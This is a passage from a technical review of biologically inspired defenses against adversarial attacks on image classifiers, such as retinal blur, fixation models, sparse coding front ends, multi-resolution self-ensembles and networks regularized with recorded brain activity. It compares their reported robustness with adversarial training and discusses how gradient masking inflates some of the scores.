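| No noise | 90% | 11% |
| No blur | 87% | 17% |
| One central fixation | 88% | 34% |
| No color loss | 89% | 43% |
| Five preset fixations | 88% | 45% |
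| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |

Removing noise harms R-Blur more than removing any other component, and noise alone reaches 30%, compared with 44% for the full version. Noise plus the same blur everywhere reaches 36%, so the distinctly retinal features, including gaze and fading color, add about 8 points. Fading color makes almost no difference. Each component's contribution is hard to measure exactly, since noise alone beats R-Blur without blur (30% against 17%) even though both contain noise.

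On ImageNet, noise alone gives 34%, 10% and 0% accuracy at budgets of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, compared with R-Blur's 35%, 18% and 2%. The retinal features therefore help mainly at the middle budget, where accuracy is falling fast. Noise was also the main source of VOneNet's robustness, but R-Blur uses plain Gaussian noise, which does not imitate cortical neurons.

### Retinal sampling and cortical fixations

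The retina also samples the world unevenly, with photoreceptors packed most densely at the fovea. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) imitated this with a model they called "retinal fixations". It resamples an image densely near a fixation point and ever more sparsely farther out, then passes the warped result to an ordinary ResNet.

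The other model, "cortical fixations", imitates the range of scales at which V1 neurons respond. It takes four square crops, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, around the same fixation point and resizes them all to 40 × 40 pixels. The smallest crop keeps fine detail, while the largest shows the surroundings at lower resolution. Each crop goes through its own small network, and a final layer combines the results. Both models average their output scores over five preset fixation points, and neither adds noise.

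On ImageNet, retinal fixations raised clean accuracy from 59.5% to 62.9%. About half of that gain came from using several views, since an ordinary network applied to five crops reached 61.3%. Cortical fixations lowered clean accuracy to 56.3%.

Vuyyuru and colleagues attacked both models end to end, with gradients passing through the sampling and cropping. Most of their tests used only 5 or 20 PGD steps, but they also ran longer attacks on ten ImageNet categories. With 300 steps of ε/20, accuracy was as follows:

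| L∞ budget | Ordinary ResNet | Five ordinary crops | Retinal fixations | Cortical fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 89.4% | 91.2% | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.001 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| 0.005 | 19.4% | 15.8% | 43.4% | 42.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by less than half a point at the tested budgets. The gains are therefore probably real, but they are large only around 0.005, or 1.3 brightness levels, and nearly disappear at twice that budget. The range is even smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, where Shah and Raj found that retinal sampling kept 8% accuracy at 0.002 and none at 0.004. Retinal sampling also lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points in those tests, so the gain in clean accuracy may depend on the training setup.

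On CIFAR-10, both mechanisms were less robust than an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. That network was also much wider, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the training method. The gap was smaller for confident mistakes, where the correct label is not among the network's top three. By that measure, both mechanisms came close to adversarial training at a budget of 0.005.

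In the reviews published with the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer noted that the mechanisms matched adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only at a budget of 0.001. Vuyyuru and colleagues speculate that their mechanisms stop working at about the point where people begin to notice the perturbation, and that human vision handles larger changes with something like a separate anomaly detector. The reviewer, however, thought that people would not notice even a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is about six times 0.005. If so, the two mechanisms leave much of human robustness unexplained.

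It is also unclear why uneven sampling helps. Shrinking a picture evenly and enlarging it again made the network less robust than the baseline, so loss of detail alone does not explain the benefit. Vuyyuru and colleagues suggest that uneven sampling pushes a network to rely on larger features. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the opposite effects of two such similar operations needed a clearer explanation.

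### Repeated glimpses

The idea that changing the point of gaze could defeat an attack dates to at least 2015. In early tests, a perturbation made for one crop of a picture often failed on other crops. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, objected that a real attacker would make one perturbation that works across many crops. Their model classifies a picture from a few small glimpses at locations it selects. PGD at 2/255 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 70.1% to 0.3%. They concluded that the selection step's lack of a usable gradient does not by itself make a model robust.

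*SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025) also uses glimpses, but rebuilds the picture from them. It divides a 224-pixel picture into a grid of 16 squares. Each glimpse keeps one square in full and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A recurrent network, which carries information from one glimpse to the next, fills in the missing pixels. It learned to do this from clean pictures only. A separate controller chooses the next square and never repeats one. Its training rewarded choices that led the classifier to the correct label.

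After three glimpses, the system has received about a third of the original pixels. The rebuilt picture then goes to an ordinary classifier that needs no retraining, which also limits the training required. More glimpses would supply more detail but also more of the perturbation, and in the team's tests four or five glimpses did worse than three.

The team tested two versions of the system against Auto-PGD on ImageNet. One uses hand-picked fixation points, which lets gradients pass through the rest of the system. The other is the full system with its learned controller.

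| Network | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with fixed glimpses | 23.3% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-18 with learned glimpses | 28.6% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| ResNet-50 with fixed glimpses | 51.3% | 47.7% | 36.5% |
| ResNet-50 with learned glimpses | 55.4% | 51.9% | 40.4% |
| ResNet-50, fast adversarial training | 49.6% | 42.4% | 30.8% |

On these figures, SAFER-AiD beats adversarial training even at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255, but there are good reasons to doubt the result. The attack on the full system did not use gradients through the controller, and Liu and colleagues say it is not a fair test of the learned glimpses. The figures for fixed glimpses are more meaningful, but each glimpse still samples the periphery at random. A strong attack would average gradients over many random samples, and Liu and colleagues report only ordinary Auto-PGD.

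With the same front end, ResNet-50 keeps six times as much accuracy at 4/255 as ResNet-18, which is also puzzling because both classifiers should benefit if the reconstruction removes most of the perturbation. The baseline is weak too. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested keeps 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than either version of SAFER-AiD keeps under a weaker attack.

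Liu and colleagues focus more on black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot compute gradients through the defended system. They used one vision transformer to generate perturbations of up to 16/255 and tested them on others, using only pictures that every target network classified correctly when clean. SAFER-AiD raised average accuracy by 9.6 to 21.6 points, depending on the attack and the source network. Most of this gain came from the sampling and reconstruction, since learned glimpses were only about 3 to 4 points better than random ones.

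Another test of SAFER-AiD used an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. At 16/255, average accuracy was 47.9% with SAFER-AiD and 32.7% without it. This attack must be very weak, because PGD at 1/255 normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) also found gains for two glimpse-based models in a black-box setting, but this doesn't show how robust they are to white-box attacks.

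A model can also select parts of a picture without taking glimpses one after another. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, built a vision transformer that decides at each layer which patches to process. They trained it on 100 ImageNet categories and compared it with an ordinary transformer of the same size:

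| Target share of patches | Clean | Average over attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80.9% | 26.3% | 56.0% |
| 100% | 84.5% | 32.5% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 81.9% | 33.3% | 57.8% |
| 20% | 75.4% | 45.9% | 48.2% |

Processing fewer patches raises accuracy under attack but lowers it on clean and corrupted pictures. With all patches, the model beats the ordinary transformer on all three measures, so its multi-scale features help even without patch selection. The gain under attack from using only 20% of patches needs more caution, because a yes-or-no choice of patches can interfere with gradients. Akkaya and colleagues did not compare the model with adversarial training, and they say it is not a faithful model of biology, since it processes the periphery in as much detail as the center.

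Repeated glimpses can be combined with adversarial training. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a network that takes repeated glimpses of a picture, and found that more glimpses made it more robust.

### The gap-junction filter

Neighboring photoreceptors in the retina share current through gap junctions, small electrical connections that smooth out noise. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modeled this with one simulated photoreceptor per pixel. The voltage V_i of photoreceptor i follows

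c · dV_i/dt = −g_L(V_i − E_L) + Σ_j g_gap(V_j − V_i) + I_i

where c is the cell's capacitance, I_i the current produced by light at that pixel, and the sum runs over neighboring cells. The term with g_L pulls the voltage back toward its resting value E_L. The gap-junction term pulls each voltage toward those of its neighbors, and a larger g_gap gives more smoothing. The filter simulates 300 milliseconds, takes each cell's peak voltage and passes the resulting picture to an ordinary network.

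On grayscale CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with this filter kept 47.5% accuracy under 30-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.03, close to the standard limit of 8/255. Adding random black and white pixels during training raised this to 83.1%, and an Inception network reached 85.0%. The filter also beat adversarial training in the team's tests. Taken at face value, 85% would be far above the 73.71% that the strongest color CIFAR-10 network keeps under AutoAttack.

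The figures are high because Yue and colleagues made the adversarial pictures without using gradients through the filter, then filtered and classified them. The results also show one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking, which is that a one-step attack lowers accuracy more than an iterative one. The ResNet-50 trained with random pixels kept 75.7% accuracy under a one-step attack at 0.015 but 83.1% under PGD with 30 steps and twice the budget.

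Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a 600-layer recurrent network so that gradients could pass through it. Both attacks succeeded against this version, and the gain in robustness disappeared. They conclude that the filter probably masks gradients. They add that the brain may benefit from the same effect, because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. Such masking would not protect an artificial system, since an attacker can compute the gradients on a copy of the filter.

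## Two brain-inspired defenses at the standard CIFAR-10 budget

Researchers usually judge adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, where an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Most brain-inspired defenses fail at this budget or have not been tested at it. Two that don't train on adversarial images have come close to the robustness of adversarially trained networks in their developers' tests. One is a sparse autoencoder from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the other is Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Both use random steps and operations with poor gradients, so their scores depend heavily on how the attack handles them.

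### How the sparse autoencoder works

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, put an encoder and a decoder in front of an ordinary classifier. The encoder describes each small patch of the picture using a dictionary of 500 patterns, called atoms. Each atom covers 4 × 4 pixels in three colors, or 48 numbers. Since 48 atoms could already describe any such patch, the dictionary is highly overcomplete. The team learned it from clean pictures by minimizing, over all patches,

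½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁

where x is a patch, D the dictionary and α the weights that rebuild the patch from the atoms. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most weights to zero. With so many atoms to choose from, a typical patch matches a few strongly and most of them weakly, so the encoder can discard the weak matches.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 225 overlapping patches. For each one, the encoder does the following:

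1. It compares the patch with every atom, which gives 500 coefficients.
2. It keeps the 50 largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. This imitates lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbors.
3. It drops each of the 50 with a probability of 95%, leaving 2.5 on average. This imitates unreliable synapses and happens both in training and in use.
4. It sets any remaining coefficient below a threshold to zero and reduces the others to their sign, multiplied by a constant for each atom.

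The threshold for an atom d is 3ε‖d‖₁, where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the atom's numbers. An attacker who changes each pixel value by at most ε can change the coefficient by at most ε‖d‖₁, a third of the threshold. For example, if ‖d‖₁ is 5 and ε is 8/255, the attacker can move the coefficient by up to 0.16, and the threshold is 0.47. A coefficient of 0.70 will always stay above the threshold, but one of 0.60 can drop below it and become zero. The attacker can therefore switch a coefficient on or off but can't reverse its sign.

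The decoder turns the code back into an array the size of the original picture, and a small standard network, ResNet-32, classifies that array. The team trained the decoder and classifier together on clean pictures. The decoder's output doesn't have to look like the original. To classify a picture, the system processes it ten times with different random drops and averages the results.

### Attacks adapted to the autoencoder

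Gradients can't pass through a step that reduces a number to its sign, because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged. The team's white-box attack therefore replaces the sign function with a smooth one when computing gradients, and averages 40 gradients at each of 20 steps to deal with the random drops. The autoencoder kept 61.28% accuracy under this attack, about 19 points more than a PGD-trained network of the same design.

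Bakiskan and colleagues then found a much stronger attack. They kept the encoder but trained a new decoder to reconstruct the original picture, and trained a new classifier on the reconstructions. Because this substitute autoencoder's output resembles its input, they could compute the gradient at the reconstructed picture and apply it directly to the original, as if the autoencoder changed nothing. Perturbations made this way lowered the real defense's accuracy to 39.53%.

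The team also removed parts of the encoder one at a time, retrained the system and attacked it again:

| Version | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer from substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autoencoder | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| No threshold or quantization | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| No random drops | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| No selection of the top 50 | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

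Thresholding and quantization add about 23 points under the white-box attack but only 1.6 under the transfer attack, so most of their apparent benefit is gradient masking. The masking is even clearer in the version without random drops. The white-box attack barely affects that version, but perturbations computed on a different network cut its accuracy by more than half. Selecting the strongest coefficients is the most useful step, since removing it reduces the system's lowest score by 16 points.

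A transfer attack from an ordinary adversarially trained network also reduced the full system's accuracy more than the white-box attack did (to 57.76%, compared with 61.28%), which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking.

### The comparison with PGD training and TRADES

All the networks below use the ResNet-32 classifier. The adversarially trained ones trained at 8/255.

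| CIFAR-10 defense | Clean | Lowest accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.10% | 0% |
| PGD training | 79.41% | 42.05% |
| One-step training | 80.86% | 42.42% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 45.79% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 80.06% | 39.53% |

The autoencoder is about as accurate as the PGD-trained network on clean images and 2.5 points less accurate under attack. TRADES is 6.3 points better under attack but 4.9 points worse on clean images. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, a shorter version of the paper, describes the result as slightly worse than adversarial training. That is fair for these small networks, but the strongest CIFAR-10 models are now more than 73% accurate under attack.

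To make the test fair, the team gave the attacks on the adversarially trained networks about as much computing time as the attack on the autoencoder. The attacks on those networks ran 100 PGD steps from each of 50 starting points, or 5,000 gradient computations per picture. The attack on the autoencoder ran 20 steps from a single starting point and computed 40 gradients per step, for a total of 800 slower computations. But equal computing time does not make two attacks equally strong. Extra starting points add little against a network with reliable gradients, as Mądry and colleagues found, but may add much more when the gradients are unreliable.

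The autoencoder did better on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories that the team cropped to 160 × 160 pixels:

| L∞ budget | Sparse autoencoder | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 79.36% | 80.97% | 80.08% |
| 2/255 | 76.03% | 75.31% | 75.67% |
| 4/255 | 72.81% | 68.81% | 70.75% |
| 8/255 | 65.45% | 53.32% | 59.46% |

Here the autoencoder leads TRADES by 6 points at 8/255. Bakiskan and colleagues note that the training set of 9,469 images may be too small for adversarial training to work well. The autoencoder also loses only 14 points between clean images and 8/255, which is odd because it loses 40 on CIFAR-10. The larger images may help, but the attack may also work less well on them.

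### Later work on sparse, strong activations

The same group soon dropped the randomness. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021), the encoder keeps the 15 largest coefficients of each patch and applies the threshold with no random drops. This makes the defense easier to attack properly, and the team also tested L2 and L1 budgets:

| CIFAR-10 defense | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.6 | L1 30 |
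|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 79.41% | 42.03% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 42.87% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse coding, no random drops | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

The new front end is 6 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and 5 points less accurate under L∞ attacks. Its large lead under L1 attacks is plausible, because the adversarial training used only L∞ perturbations. An L1 attack on the front end, like an L∞ attack, still has to switch coefficients on or off.

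However, the front end's accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the attack. With 10 random starting points, its accuracy at 8/255 was 46.89%, which would have put it ahead of both adversarially trained networks. With 100 starting points, accuracy fell to 38.43%, and letting gradients pass through the top 30 coefficients instead of the top 15 lowered it to 37.33%. A single attack of 1,000 steps left it at 57.13%. The attack gained a lot from new starting points but little from more steps, so it was probably following poor gradients and succeeding partly by luck. Even more starting points might therefore lower the accuracy further.

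The group's next design, described in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow, 2022), spread sparsity over the first six blocks of VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network. During training, an extra term for each block strengthens the most active 10% of filters at each position and weakens the rest. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. Each block also divides its activations by a local average, so that strong responses suppress weak ones, and keeps only the top 20%.

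This network kept 21.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, compared with 10.4% for an ordinary VGG-16. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 87.3% against 92.5%. It gained far more on images with Gaussian noise, where accuracy rose from 26.6% to 64.0%.

Puranik, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Robustness via Tilted Exponential Layer*, got better results by changing only the first layer. They started from communication theory instead of neuroscience and treated each filter as a template for one possible message in a noisy signal. Training raises

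(1/t) · log[(1/M) · Σ exp(t·aᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the activation of filter i, M the number of filters and t a positive constant. With a large t, this is close to the largest activation, so training mostly strengthens the filters that already match best. In use, the filters compete at every position through a softmax, which turns their activations into shares that add up to 1, and the layer then sets the small shares to zero.

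Their tests of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 used AutoAttack, with adversarial training at 2/255:

| Network | Clean | L∞ 2/255 | L2 0.25 | L1 3 | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% | 72.3% |
| Hebbian blocks | 87.7% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 77.0% |
| Tilted exponential layer | 88.3% | 41.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 80.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 88.0% | 72.8% | 72.6% | 51.3% | 79.4% |
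| Tilted layer and adversarial training | 86.4% | 66.8% | 71.0% | 64.5% | 80.4% |

The tilted layer and adversarial training have almost the same clean accuracy, but adversarial training is 31 points better under L∞ attacks, even at a quarter of the standard budget. The tilted layer is slightly better on average across corruptions and much better on the hardest ones. At the highest severity of low contrast, it scores 66.0%, compared with 18.3% for the adversarially trained network. Combining the two lowers accuracy by 6 points under the L∞ attack used in training and raises it by 13 points under L1.

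### How Ensemble Everything Everywhere works

Human eyes make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades, which shift the image on the retina even when a person stares at one spot. Larger movements show the same object at different levels of blur and color. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) suggests that seeing many versions of an object at once makes human vision robust.

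Their network receives four copies of each CIFAR picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. The method adds noise to each copy, shifts it by up to 3 pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them into one input with 12 channels instead of 3. Most of the tests used a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for a few more epochs on these stacks.

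The method also uses predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the activity of each layer and found that attacks on the final output mostly didn't change the predictions from earlier layers. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on many of its middle layers still predict a dog. Combining the layers' predictions should therefore force an attacker to fool many layers at once.

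Averaging their scores would not be enough, because one badly fooled layer could outweigh the rest. Suppose two layers score "dog" at 4 and "car" at 1, while a fooled layer scores "dog" at 0 and "car" at 20. The average is 2.7 for "dog" and 7.3 for "car". Fort and Lakshminarayanan's pooling rule, CrossMax, works differently:

1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The two correct layers now have 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", and the fooled layer has −20 and 0.
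2. It subtracts each category's highest score across the layers. Both are 0 here, so nothing changes.
3. It takes the median for each category, which is 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so "dog" wins.

When the predictors are layers of one network, CrossMax takes the third-highest score instead of the median, because early layers are less accurate. The strongest version also pools three separately trained networks in the same way.

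### The reported scores

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the models with AutoAttack's version for randomized networks. "Light" adversarial training means a few epochs on images from a one-step attack at 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy after both of AutoAttack's attacks.

| Three pooled networks | Clean | Headline accuracy at 8/255 | After both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
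| CIFAR-10, light adversarial training | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100, light adversarial training | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |

The best adversarially trained models on the leaderboard at the time scored 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. By its headline figures, the method nearly matched the CIFAR-10 record without adversarial training and beat both records with a small amount of it.

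There were reasons to doubt this even before anyone designed a better attack. The headline figures appear to come from running the attacked images through the network again, which gives it another chance to get the right answer because its noise is random. The accuracy remaining after both attacks is lower than the headline figure in every row. By that measure, the version with adversarial training is about a point below the CIFAR-10 record and about level with the CIFAR-100 record, while the version without it is behind on both. The CIFAR-10 tests also used only 128 images, so the sampling error is about plus or minus 7 or 8 points.

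Fort and Lakshminarayanan also offered visual evidence. When they changed a picture to raise the model's score for a chosen category, the result looked like that category to a person. For example, they turned a plain gray picture into a recognizable apple. They argue that a model whose adversarial pictures make sense to people will also be robust. But these demonstrations used limits of 128/255 or more on the size of the changes, so they are little evidence of what an attacker can do within 8/255.

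### The re-evaluation

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) tested the defense for gradient masking and built an attack to get around it. CrossMax is a likely source of masking because a median or third-highest score depends mainly on one layer at a time. If a gradient step fools that layer, another may replace it.

Their corrected results at 8/255 are far below the original scores:

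| Dataset | Before the adapted attack | Under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The first version of the paper reported accuracy near zero, which was too low because of a programming error. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round could add another 8/255 to the previous round's picture, so the total could reach 160/255. Fort found the error, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it and corrected their results.

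In a reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) points out that the re-evaluation used a simplified demonstration model, which may be why its CIFAR-10 score started at 62% instead of 72%. Fort ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger model, which pools all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. If the true figure is close to 20%, it is less than half the original 48% and about half the record that the defense had seemed to beat. The two sides still disagree about how much robustness remains, but both sets of results show that the first scores were much too high.

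Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience agreed with the model that an attacked picture of a house showed a road and an attacked picture of the sea showed a mountain. The audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures invalid for similar reasons, but a correction of that size would recover only a small part of the 51 points lost on that dataset.

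Zhang and colleagues could not test the adversarially trained version because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models, so its 78% was measured only under the original attack. Most of that score comes from pooling, since a single adversarially trained network without pooling kept only 32.03% after both attacks. A similar case suggests that adversarial training may not keep the 78% from falling under an adapted attack. Boytsov (2025) put a front end on adversarially trained networks and chose among them at random. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack adapted to it.

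### What a claim of parity requires

Stronger attacks lowered VOneNet's accuracy at 1/255 by a few points, but they removed most of Ensemble Everything Everywhere's accuracy at 8/255. Results at the larger budget deserve more suspicion because an ordinary network has no accuracy left there. If a defense appears to match adversarial training at 8/255 without training on adversarial examples, either it is a breakthrough or the attack has failed, and AutoAttack alone is not enough to determine which. The attack has to be adapted to the specific steps that block or scramble the defense's gradients.

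The sparse autoencoder has faced an attack of this kind, but from its own designers. They made a serious attempt to break it using a substitute decoder, which lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than the white-box attack had. But they used only one starting point per picture, and the group's later front end lost 8 points when the number of starting points rose from 10 to 100. The autoencoder's true accuracy under attack is therefore probably below 39.53%. A better attack would widen its gap behind PGD training on CIFAR-10 and could erase its lead on Imagenette.

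## Networks trained to match recorded brain activity

VOneNet, R-Blur and the sparse autoencoder copy features of biological vision that their designers chose in advance. Researchers can avoid that choice by recording how a visual cortex responds to a set of pictures, then training an ordinary network both to classify pictures and to respond to them in a way similar to the cortex. They hope the network will learn whatever makes biological vision robust, even if nobody yet knows what that is.

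### The combined objective

Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L = L_task + α · L_brain

L_task is the usual classification loss. L_brain measures how far the network's internal responses are from the recorded brain activity, and α sets the weight of L_brain.

Researchers define L_brain in two main ways. Some add an output layer that predicts the recorded responses from the network's features, and use the squared prediction error. Others compare pairs of pictures, so that two pictures with similar effects on the brain should also have similar effects on the network. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used pairs, with

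L_brain = [arctanh(S_net) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

S_brain is the cosine similarity between the brain's responses to the two pictures, after subtracting its average response to all pictures. S_net is the same quantity for the network. Both run from −1 to 1, and the arctanh function stretches the ends of that range, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.95 becomes about seven times as large as the gap between 0.10 and 0.15 before squaring. Li and colleagues preferred this loss to fitting the neurons through an added output layer, because such a layer can recombine a network's features to fit the neurons even when the features are arranged quite differently.

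Single recordings make poor training targets because neurons are noisy. In Li and colleagues' mouse data, similarities computed from single presentations had a correlation of only 0.39 with those averaged over repeats. Li and colleagues trained a second network to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions as the target, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Later studies of monkeys and people also used such a predictor, partly because it can predict responses to pictures that the subject never saw.

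### Mouse visual cortex

Li and colleagues recorded up to about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice viewing 5,100 grayscale ImageNet pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify grayscale CIFAR-10 pictures while also matching the similarities between the mice's neural responses to different pictures. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise they tested, this network kept about 50% accuracy, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network.

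To test the network against attacks, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed its classification of each of 1,000 pictures. They used PGD for L∞ perturbations and a gradient attack that follows the boundary between categories for L2 perturbations. The table gives the median size of these smallest perturbations, so a larger number means a more robust network.

| Training | Median L∞ | In brightness levels | Median L2 |
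|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Matched to another network (VGG-19) | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Matched to shuffled mouse data | 0.003 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Matched to mouse data | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.029 | 7.4 | not given |

The last row is the figure that Li and colleagues cite for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Training the network to match mouse brain activity raises the median L∞ perturbation by 36%, while adversarial training makes it more than 11 times as large. The mouse-matched network still gets more than half of the pictures wrong when each pixel can change by at most one brightness level, so it would almost certainly fail at the customary limit of 8/255. However, unlike adversarial training, Li and colleagues' method doesn't target a particular norm.

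Shuffling the data gives each pair of pictures another pair's similarity value, so the target no longer reflects how mice see. Training on this shuffled data still produces about half of the improvement on both norms. Only the rest of the gain can be credited to the true similarities, which add roughly 0.1 brightness levels to the median L∞ perturbation.

Even that part may not require a brain. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the mouse similarities have a correlation of 0.83 with the plain similarity between the two pictures' pixels. They kept Li and colleagues' loss but replaced S_brain with a simple rule based on the pixels:

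- if the pixel similarity is above 0.8, the target is 1;
- if it is below −0.8, the target is −1;
- otherwise the target is 0.

The rule trains the network, mostly in its earliest layers, to treat nearly identical pictures as the same and all others as unrelated. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the rule protected the network about as well as the mouse data did against Gaussian noise, one-step perturbations computed on another network, and a boundary attack that needs no gradients. Neither the rule nor the mouse data helped against SimBA, an attack that changes one pixel or one frequency at a time.

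All of these tests were black-box, and the boundary attack normally ran for only 50 steps, so the mouse data could still give some advantage under a strong white-box attack. But the result makes it doubtful that the V1 recordings taught the network much beyond what it could have learned from the pictures alone. Attias and colleagues compared their network with adversarially trained ones only on CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted at the highest severity, where it did worse.

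### Monkey visual cortex

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques that viewed about 24,000 grayscale ImageNet pictures. They trained a VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, to classify Tiny ImageNet pictures and to predict the neurons' responses from one of its middle layers. Their objective has no fixed α. Instead, training adjusts the balance through two noise parameters, σ_c for classification and σ_n for the neurons:

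L = L_task/σ_c² + L_brain/(2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

A larger σ reduces the weight of its loss, and the logarithms stop training from simply making both parameters huge.

The team ran no attacks and included no adversarially trained network, so the results apply only to corruptions. For each of 14 corruption types, they divided the network's accuracy by an ordinary network's, then averaged the ratios.

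| Network | Corruption score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 49.3% |
| Trained with monkey data | 118% | 46.3% |
| Trained with shuffled monkey data | 98% | 44.7% |

A score of 118% can mean a gain of only a few percentage points. If the ordinary network gets 20% of corrupted pictures right, a network scoring 118% gets 23.6% right. The brain-matched network improved on nine of the 14 types of corruption, mainly noise, blur and digital damage, but did no better on weather, much like VOneNet.

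Shuffled data gave no benefit here, so this study is stronger evidence than the mouse study that the content of the recordings matters. Safarani and colleagues also trained many versions of the network with different amounts of monkey data. The versions that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after allowing for differences in clean accuracy. However, nobody ran the pixel-similarity control on this network.

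In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of six macaques and fine-tuned networks to match the recordings. IT is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. The closer a network's responses were to those of animals left out of the training, the more robust it was to attacks and the more its errors resembled people's. The gains did not extend to kinds of object missing from the training pictures, which suggests that the networks had learned something about particular objects rather than a general way of seeing. The main results compare networks that differ in their similarity to IT, and do not compare them with adversarially trained networks.

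### Human brain scans

Researchers can record human brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that reflect the combined activity of many thousands of neurons at each point. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) used scans of a person viewing about 9,800 photographs. They trained seven versions of a ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories, matching each version to one region along the visual pathway, from V1 to TO (temporal-occipital).

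All seven matched networks did better than the unmatched one under L∞ PGD attacks at a range of perturbation sizes, and matching later brain regions helped more. Matching V1 or V2 gave the smallest gains, V4 gave larger ones, and TO gave the largest. The order was the same under AutoAttack and several other attacks, and similar with scans of three other people. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100.

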